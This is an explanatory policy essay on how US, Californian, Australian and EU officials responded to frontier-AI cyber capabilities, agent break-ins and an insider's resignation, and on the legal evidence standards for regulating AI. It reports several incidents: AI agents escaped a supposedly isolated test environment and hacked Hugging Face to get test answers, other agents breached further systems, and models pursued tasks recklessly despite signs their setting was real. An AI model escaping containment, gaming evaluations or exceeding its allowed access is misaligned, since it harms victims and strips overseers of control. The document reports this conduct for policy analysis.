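Anthropic's announcement mentioned banking in the same sentence as medical records, logistics and power grids, so the naming of a sector at risk may not explain the speed of the bank meeting. Bloomberg notes that none of the examples concerned financial institutions specifically, although one browser attack could have let a hacker's website read data from a victim's bank. Bessent and Powell worked out for themselves what the finding meant for banks, because banks were their responsibility. A warning about a general capability may therefore get a faster response if it reaches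 an official already responsible for a particular sector.

Those officials could also immediately recommend that banks install security updates faster, restrict access to their systems and keep better records of activity, which is roughly what the AI Security Institute later advised. These precautions help against many flaws, so a bank can justify them without knowing which ones Mythos had found, though they could not remove the flaws that had no fix. The people who wrote the order, by contrast, had to design a new testing arrangement and decide who would run it.

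On April 7 the public had only Anthropic's claims about the model and the names of its partners. The British institute published its evaluation after the bank meeting, so an independent test result cannot explain that meeting. The institute found that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. In three of ten attempts, the model also completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours.

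Anthropic may have been more credible because it was holding back a product it could have sold. But not everyone in Washington was persuaded. One official told Axios, "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government."

Existing authority explains more. Bessent and Powell could invite bankers to a meeting without the agreement of the rest of the government, and many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry event. Regulators already required banks to hold capital against cyberattacks and other operational risks, so the subject was familiar. Trump also had authority, since he could direct federal agencies whenever he chose, and Biden had used an existing statute in 2023 to demand safety test results from AI companies. But Trump's officials had not agreed on how to use that authority.

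An order is also a bigger step than a meeting, which is easy to arrange and commits nobody, because an order assigns work, money and influence to particular agencies. Eight weeks is quick for an order, and more evidence about Mythos would not have settled which agency should run the tests.

None of this fully explains why the 2025 espionage report had a smaller visible effect. That attack was real, financial institutions were among the targets, precautions were available, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had the same powers then. But Anthropic had already stopped the attack, and the attackers had used no new techniques. The danger in April was still to come, and it affected software that almost everyone used. Anthropic also warned that other developers would soon have similar models, which gave officials an approximate deadline.

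### Did the numbers exaggerate the danger?

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the announcement came with "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". Some of them sound more alarming than the technical post justifies. The 181 Firefox exploits were successful attempts on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, not 181 separate ways into the browser. One of the three showcased flaws, in a video program, was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

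The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. By April, outside contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (May 22, 2026) gives a larger sample, drawn from 6,202 flaws in open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read) that Mythos had rated high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real, but only 62% deserved one of the top two ratings. At that rate, there would be nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software alone, so the claim of "thousands" was fair.

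A flaw also has to be useful to an attacker. The British institute tested Mythos on simulated networks with no active defenders, and could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out that most attacks use known flaws that companies have been slow to fix, so finding thousands of new ones may matter less than it seems. But it also reports that Mythos built working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox flaws that had security updates. If a model can do this within hours of an update's release, organisations that take weeks to install updates are in more danger than before, even if nobody finds another unknown flaw.

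Another objection is that other models could already do much of this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range three to 13 months). Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's lead in finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and a similar search with older models might have found many flaws too. The security start-up AISLE said even small open models recognised several of the showcased flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

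The most important practical doubt is about repairs. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or about 14%. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure, some fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that own their code can move faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos.

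The shortage of fixes is stronger evidence against Project Glasswing's early results than against the warning, since attackers can still use an unfixed flaw. It also suggests that patching was a less complete remedy than officials might have assumed in April, because finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them.

### What officials used

Almost everything officials are known to have used was public by the end of April 7. The bankers needed to know that a model could find and exploit flaws in common software, that similar models would probably follow, and that they should check their defences. Hassett's public account of the meeting, in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), is no more detailed.

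The order also matches information that was already public. Its clearinghouse addresses confirming flaws and distributing fixes, which Anthropic had called the bottleneck in May. Its arrangement for sharing models with trusted partners before a wider release resembles Project Glasswing. Graham's three requests from December 2025 all appear in some form, as government testing, shared information about flaws, and tools for defenders. The officials who wrote the order may have gotten the same ideas elsewhere. Still, much of the remedy was public four months before the announcement, so the test results probably added urgency more than new ideas about what to do.

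Officials did have two advantages over the public. Some of them heard about the danger at least a week early, and they had the prospect of using the model themselves. Access mattered more than a description of any particular flaw because it lets a government run its own tests instead of relying on a company's account. European governments were also seeking access for that purpose. The people who needed the operational detail were the software maintainers who had to repair the flaws and the specialists who design tests.

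Access on these terms leaves the public and most legislators with less information. If the National Security Agency decides that a future model has crossed the threshold, its developer may learn the result, but outsiders will not know what the model had to do to cross it. A senator who wants to turn the voluntary framework into law would have to argue from test results that most colleagues cannot see.

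## Real incidents and warnings from inside the companies

A government can classify test results, but a company may publicly disclose a break-in to its systems. In July 2026, AI agents broke into company systems. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone within a few years. Officials had detailed evidence about the break-ins, which involved limited harm, but almost no detail about the far greater harm Coxon described. They had to respond to both within about two months.

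In political science, a focusing event is a sudden harm that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), defined focusing events as sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or a sign of worse harm to come), and said that officials and the public learn of them at about the same time. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop mostly separately, and that policy changes when somebody brings them together during a short opening, which he called a policy window.

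The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a standard example of a focusing event. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills and whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and seventeen months later Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the state laws in place. Even when a focusing event leads to a law, the law can take more than a year to pass.

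### The break-ins

On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had apparently attacked it that week. It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said that two of its own models were responsible (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). The models had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access, then entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for the test.

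More disclosures followed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists three incidents that the company reported on July 30 and another that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on August 4. Forlini (2026) describes the technical reports that OpenAI and two independent research firms published on August 26. On September 4, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in May and that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks.

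Further investigation changed Anthropic's account of its incidents. In July it called its three cases closer to operational failures. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic reported a fourth case and concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It regretted making such strong claims in July about what the models believed. A legislator who relied on the July account might have required only better-isolated test environments. The September account also gives a reason to test how models behave when the isolation fails.

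Five Senate Democrats who were already worried about the administration's handling of new models wrote a letter calling the Hugging Face attack a "dramatic example" of the risks (Sen. Schiff's office, 2026). *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Sen. Warner's office, 2026) dates the letter to August 4. Two days later, Rep. Ted Lieu used the incidents to argue for his "kill switch" bill in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). On August 10, twenty-nine House Democrats asked OpenAI and Anthropic to explain themselves and called for hearings (Reuters, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026).

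One response was a bill to monitor how well AI systems can do AI research on their own, introduced by George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office, cites the previous month's break-out as a reason for the bill.

Greg Casar, who had helped lead the House letter, wanted much more detail than most officials do. In a September 2 reply to Anthropic, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), he complained that the company had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. Such logs can contain operational detail, and few legislators could interpret them. But without them, Casar had only Anthropic's account of what had happened, and the company's change of mind about its own incidents suggests that he was right to want more. An independent investigator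 can solve part of this problem. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, read the transcripts and question its employees, and has published the full transcript of the case that concerned it most.

None of this led quickly to a hearing. On September 4, four days before Coxon resigned, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found no committee preparing one. A congressional staffer told Irwin that the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void". The Senate was away until September 14, and House leaders had just cut two weeks from the calendar so members could campaign.

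### The resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on the first stage of training models. He announced his resignation on X on September 8. He accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", but did not explain how AI would kill anyone. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

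The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Like the executives' odds, his estimate can't be checked, but he still worked at Anthropic when he gave it, which made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

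Coxon also gave up his shares in the company by leaving two months before they would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He pointed out that he no longer gained anything by raising the company's value, which answers the suspicion that insiders exaggerate the danger to attract investors.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the reaction to Coxon's post with the reactions to earlier ones. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Coxon's had drawn more than 115 million by the day after he posted it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

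Rozen reported for Reuters that Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from company staff, including members who seldom debate AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session. Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the Senate committee that funds federal agencies, called for new rules.

Lichtenberg doubts that the argument made the difference, since more senior people had made it before. One of his explanations is growing anger about data centres, which use a great deal of electricity. Opposition to them became a majority view in early 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans in two polls opposed having one nearby. People who already resented the AI industry may have been more willing to believe the worst about it.

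His other explanation is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a belief more plausible each time they hear it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. An official therefore can't judge from the number of views whether Coxon was right, but can see from it that voters may ask about him.

### What officials said had moved them

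Seven acts in Congress have a reason attached, either from the members themselves or from people who reported on them.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Reason given | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 4 | Five Senate Democrats write to the administration | The Hugging Face break-in and erratic oversight of new models | No |
| August 10 | 29 House Democrats write to OpenAI and Anthropic and call for hearings | The break-ins | No |
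| August | Whitesides and Harrigan introduce their monitoring bill | The Hugging Face break-in | No, only proposed |
| September 9 | Senator Josh Hawley questions OpenAI and opens an investigation | The Hugging Face break-in, though a newspaper also credits the resignation | No |
| September 10 | Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune negotiate a safety bill | The resignation, according to unnamed sources | No, still a draft |
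| September 15 | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal press for a vote on their testing bill | The break-ins | No, only proposed |
| November 19 | 26 House members form a caucus on AI safety | The break-ins | No |

The Senate talks are the main evidence that the resignation influenced legislators. On September 10, Semafor's sources said that Coxon was a large part of the motivation for the bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Senate Republican leader John Thune, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

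The resignation may have hurried the senators, but they were already working on the bill. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Klobuchar said on July 30 that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess. Thune told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", which suggests that he had started before the break-ins too. The same week, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relayed a report that the three had been close to proposing it until Anthropic raised objections.

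Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in a letter that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the ability of such systems to damage the country's computer infrastructure, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The incidents did settle those doubts about hacking, but not doubts about extinction. The two senators had already introduced their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in September 2025. It would require developers to submit advanced systems for government testing before deployment and would penalise those that did not, according to *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* (MacKenzie).

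Both the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation led to Hawley's investigation. His letter to OpenAI asks 16 questions about the attack and gives it as the reason for them. But the resignation probably determined when he wrote, because it had been public for one day and the attack for seven weeks. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* also says he acted in light of the concerns Coxon raised.

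Whitesides, the Republican Nathaniel Moran and the Democrat Don Beyer chair the House caucus. It cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents when it launched, and seven of its 26 members are Republicans, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*. The caucus plans to propose and endorse bills, and to bring developers, independent experts and officials together quickly to brief members after serious incidents. These briefings could help when early accounts turn out to be wrong, if the independent experts have access to more than the company's first statement.

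### What stopped a law

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the Senate draft as of September 14 would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had just signed two such laws, one on independent assessment of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and one that creates a register of AI auditors. Both are binding, unlike anything in the table, and legislators had introduced both in 2025. Someone very worried about AI could therefore oppose the federal draft to protect existing state rules.

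Enforcement was also in dispute. In July, Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose risks publicly, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised her own concerns on September 9. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) describes a split over how far the bill should go, and *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that members were divided even within their own parties.

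On September 14, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He also argued that no industry's leaders had ever asked for rules that could bankrupt them, and that China would not slow down. His post did not deny the break-ins, which OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted. But people can still dismiss the alarm over a confirmed incident. Irwin quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who had already called the alarm that followed the Hugging Face attack "another Covid hoax".

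House leaders were less hostile but no more helpful. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and indicated that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the election was essentially gone.

Some senators tried a shortcut, asking the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single member objects. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that John Kennedy, a Republican, failed to pass his AI Emergency Button Act this way. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also failed with a bill for an AI Safety Board because Cruz objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, adds that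 two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and tax service, passed the Senate. Cruz had called the risk scary three weeks earlier, so a senator who is alarmed about a danger can still oppose a colleague's bill to address it.

The main talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there was no bipartisan agreement on the text and that the committee could not take it up until after the election. An executive order and a voluntary accord came the same day, and neither needed a vote in Congress. Two weeks later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the June order's testing framework covered.

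A more detailed account of the danger would not have removed these obstacles, except perhaps Trump's disbelief. The senators needed detail about the remedy, such as who could stop a model's release and which state laws would remain in force.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms and take over in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Before the vote, House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, which could force a company to hand over logs like those Casar requested. Any bill Democrats pass will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

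### Governments that already had powers

The American executive branch acted without waiting for Congress on June 12, when the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked authority to restrict Anthropic, according to the Senate Democrats' letter. The Next Web says that the White House forced two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline worldwide. The senators objected that such unpredictable action would push customers toward Chinese models. The restriction was the most forceful American measure of the summer, and it came before the Hugging Face attack, the resignation and any of the summer's disclosures.

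An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Ministers had no warning to act on during those three months. A duty to report incidents promptly would deal with that delay, and legislators can justify one without a theory of how AI might cause extinction.

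The European Commission had the clearest powers. Since August 2 the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, because their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

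The break-ins gave the Commission specific conduct to investigate, with dates, companies and victims, while Coxon's warning described a future event that breaks no existing rule. The Commission may still lack authority over the break-ins. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing, and more technical detail about the attacks would not settle what the exemption means.

### Can the two causes be told apart?

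Four days before the resignation, Irwin reported that the break-ins had led to letters and a few bills but no hearing. Within two days of Coxon's post, many more members were demanding rules. On timing alone, the resignation looks like a stronger cause of the attention than the break-ins.

In those same days, however, members of Congress were also returning from recess. The technical reports on the Hugging Face attack were two weeks old, and the German incident had just become public. On September 9, OpenAI wrote to congressional offices urging Congress to pass safety legislation.

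Leike in 2024 and Sharma in February 2026 gave general warnings when there were no break-ins of this kind to point to, and Congress did little. The break-ins alone did not prompt much more action in August. The incidents may have made Coxon more believable, but an incident followed by a warning from insiders was evidently not enough by itself. In July, after the OpenAI break-out, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the government to support tools for slowing AI development, and the political response was much weaker than the response to Coxon. The recess, anger about data centres and luck in what spreads on social media may account for the rest of his success.

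The reasons officials gave in writing are better evidence of why they acted than the order of events. Members who posted on X or spoke on television in September were mostly responding to Coxon, but they usually cited the break-ins when they had to justify a bill, an inquiry or a caucus in a formal document. The people who credited the resignation with a role in the Senate talks would not give their names. Officials may have chosen the reason that was easiest to defend, since a colleague can doubt a researcher's prediction more easily than an intrusion that the company responsible has admitted.

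Comparing the contents of the bills and the warnings does not separate the causes either. The Whitesides bill is about AI that improves itself, which was Coxon's subject, but it cited the Hugging Face attack and appeared a month before he resigned. The Hawley-Blumenthal and Klobuchar bills were also under way before September. This fits Kingdon's account, in which people with proposals wait for a problem that will help advance them. Both warnings drew more attention to existing proposals, but Congress had not enacted any of them by early December.

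## What a bill or a rule needs in writing

Representative Ted Lieu, who cited the July break-ins to argue for his "kill switch" bill, was once much harder to persuade. In 2023 he called himself "freaked out" by the most capable AI systems, but a year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he was not convinced that Congress had to restrict them. He told Politico that maybe people should be scared, but that to write a law he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm". By August 2026 he could name a threat, AI agents acting outside their developers' control, and a kill switch is an obvious remedy for it.

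Naming the harm is a small part of drafting a law, though. Most of the text sets out what people must do about it.

### Four decisions for a drafter

A drafter has to decide whom the law covers, what triggers a duty, what people must then do, and who enforces it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a useful example because it deals with catastrophes that have not happened.

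Coverage under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depends mostly on two numbers. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The numbers serve as proxies for danger because models that take more computing to train tend to be more capable, and an official can check the numbers without understanding biology or hacking. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by late January 2026 OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI was large enough for the heavier duties to apply.

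The drafters did need to describe the threat to write the trigger. They defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or by evading its developer's or user's control. This short description of the mechanism includes no probability or date, and in its findings the legislature says only that "there is concern" that advanced systems could have such capabilities.

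The definition also excludes information that people can find elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". At the Senate forum in 2023, Mark Zuckerberg objected to Tristan Harris that such information was already available, and California law now makes that an exception. Lawyers could argue for a long time over how similar the form has to be.

The duties and their enforcement take up much more of the text. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

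An incident report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Companies may black out anything in their published documents that would endanger public safety or national security, but they must explain the omission as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible way to handle operational detail, because readers learn that something is missing and an investigator can ask for it later.

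A definition can also miss the event that worries people most. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as anyone has reported, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the attack under SB 53 unless the agents' behaviour fit the fourth kind.

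### Why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed another

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take "reasonable care" that their models did not cause "severe harm" such as mass casualties, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve and agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. He also called for "empirical evidence and science", which is why people who want regulators to wait often cite the veto.

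He objected mostly to the bill's coverage and duties. It applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and it imposed strict standards on the large models even for basic uses. He wanted rules based on an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected any suggestion that it lacked empirical evidence in a statement from his office.

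A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which again covered only the largest models. By then a state working group had given him a report on frontier AI, and the law's findings cite that report and recent advances in what models could do. SB 53 also imposed much lighter duties. It has no general duty of reasonable care and mostly requires companies to disclose how they manage the danger. The documents don't show whether the new evidence or the lighter duties mattered more. But no AI catastrophe had happened in between, so Newsom evidently did not need proof of one before signing.

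### Auditors before audits

Under SB 53, companies describe and assess their own work. An earlier version of the bill required a yearly independent audit, and an earlier version of a 2025 law on companion chatbots required regular ones, but the versions that passed included neither requirement.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) cites a letter from business groups complaining that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no settled procedures and no body to discipline bad auditors. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors independent. More evidence about catastrophic risk would not have supplied those rules.

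Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026 that begin to fill the gap. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 before carrying out the audits it covers, and to avoid conflicts of interest (official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for choosing "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

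Both laws impose duties, but neither requires an AI company to hire an auditor. The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), rules out any such requirement under that law. Earlier drafts, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), went further. One would have helped companies with certified models defend themselves in court, and a later one would have created a commission to develop safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to develop standards for every industry. The enacted law has no commission, and the state Senate approved the final amendments 37 to 0.

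SB 813 refers to "the risks posed by an AI system or model" without naming a particular danger. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, still used a frightening warning to explain it. Newsom signed the bill the day after Jacob Coxon resigned, and McNerney said that day that "just this week" people had learned of "real threats to humanity" from AI (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The legislature had finished with the bill on August 30, so the resignation did not influence its text.

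Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, is largely modelled on SB 53 but goes further by making large developers pay for an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors can see whatever material they reasonably need, and the state attorney general can read their reports. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

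| Bill | Danger it describes | Main duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Severe harm, such as mass casualties | Developers take reasonable care to prevent it | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, by three routes | Developers disclose how they manage the danger and report incidents | Signed in September 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53 | Similar disclosure, plus a yearly outside audit | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 |
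| SB 813 | None in particular | A state agency sets criteria for expert verifiers | Signed in September 2026 |
| AB 1405 | None in particular | AI auditors register and stay independent | Signed in September 2026 |

The Illinois audits check whether a company keeps its own published commitments, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company that promises little could pass easily. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The legislature passed it in May, two months before the break-ins, so legislators did not need such an incident to act.

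### What American courts require of regulators

Legislatures can act on less evidence than regulators can. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Courts are stricter about laws that restrict or compel speech, so some disclosure rules could be harder to defend. Lieu's demand for a named harm was mainly a political judgment about what Congress should do, as the Constitution would probably have allowed Congress to act on much less.

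A federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, answer the important comments on it, and defend the final version in court from a written record. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not properly considered requiring airbags alone. The Court held that an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency therefore needs evidence about the danger and the remedy, and an explanation of how the remedy would address the danger.

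The best-known ruling on how much danger an agency must show concerned benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck the limit down. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that OSHA first had to find that the existing level posed a significant risk and that a lower limit would reduce it.

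Stevens gave a rough idea of what "significant" meant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes might. He added that OSHA did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty" and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. OSHA then estimated the risk and adopted the same limit in 1987, so the missing detail had delayed the rule by about nine years.

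The benzene ruling interprets one workplace safety law, so Congress could set a lower standard of proof for AI. If Congress used similar wording instead, an agency would have to estimate how likely a harm is and show that its rule would help. Dario Amodei's 25% estimate is far above one in a thousand, but an agency could hardly defend an estimate with no defined outcome or method. Results from tests like those on Claude Mythos Preview would be a better start.

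The agency also needs clear authority. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Regulators now take a bigger legal risk when they use old powers to deal with new AI dangers, as the four senators asked the CFPB to do about cloned voices.

### Europe's "concrete identifiable risk"

The European Union's precautionary principle lets officials act before the science is settled, but it doesn't let them act on a guess. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99). The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued, and in 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban.

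The court ruled that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. But officials could act before the harm was fully proved if the best available data supported their concern. They could also depart from the opinion of their own scientific committee, which saw no immediate danger, if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. *Pfizer* therefore allows action on weaker evidence than the benzene ruling does. The 2023 sentence on extinction would probably still not be enough by itself, because it contains an expert opinion and no data.

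*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act to the principles of precaution and proportionality. The Act also sets its own standard for one kind of warning, the "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a panel of independent scientists can send this alert to the Commission's AI Office if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The alert must identify a contact at the company and describe the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, for instance by opening an investigation.

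The article sets a fairly low level of proof, "reason to suspect", and does not require a probability, a date or a known victim, but the warning must be about a particular model. Coxon's statement about the whole industry would therefore fail, even if true, while a test showing that a named model can break into company networks would probably pass. The panel can also report, without describing any harm, that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk, which depend mainly on how capable the model is.

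Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until it gained its full powers over these models in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's 60 members until June 1, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could issue an alert for ten of those twelve months. On October 9 the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents in which models had escaped control.

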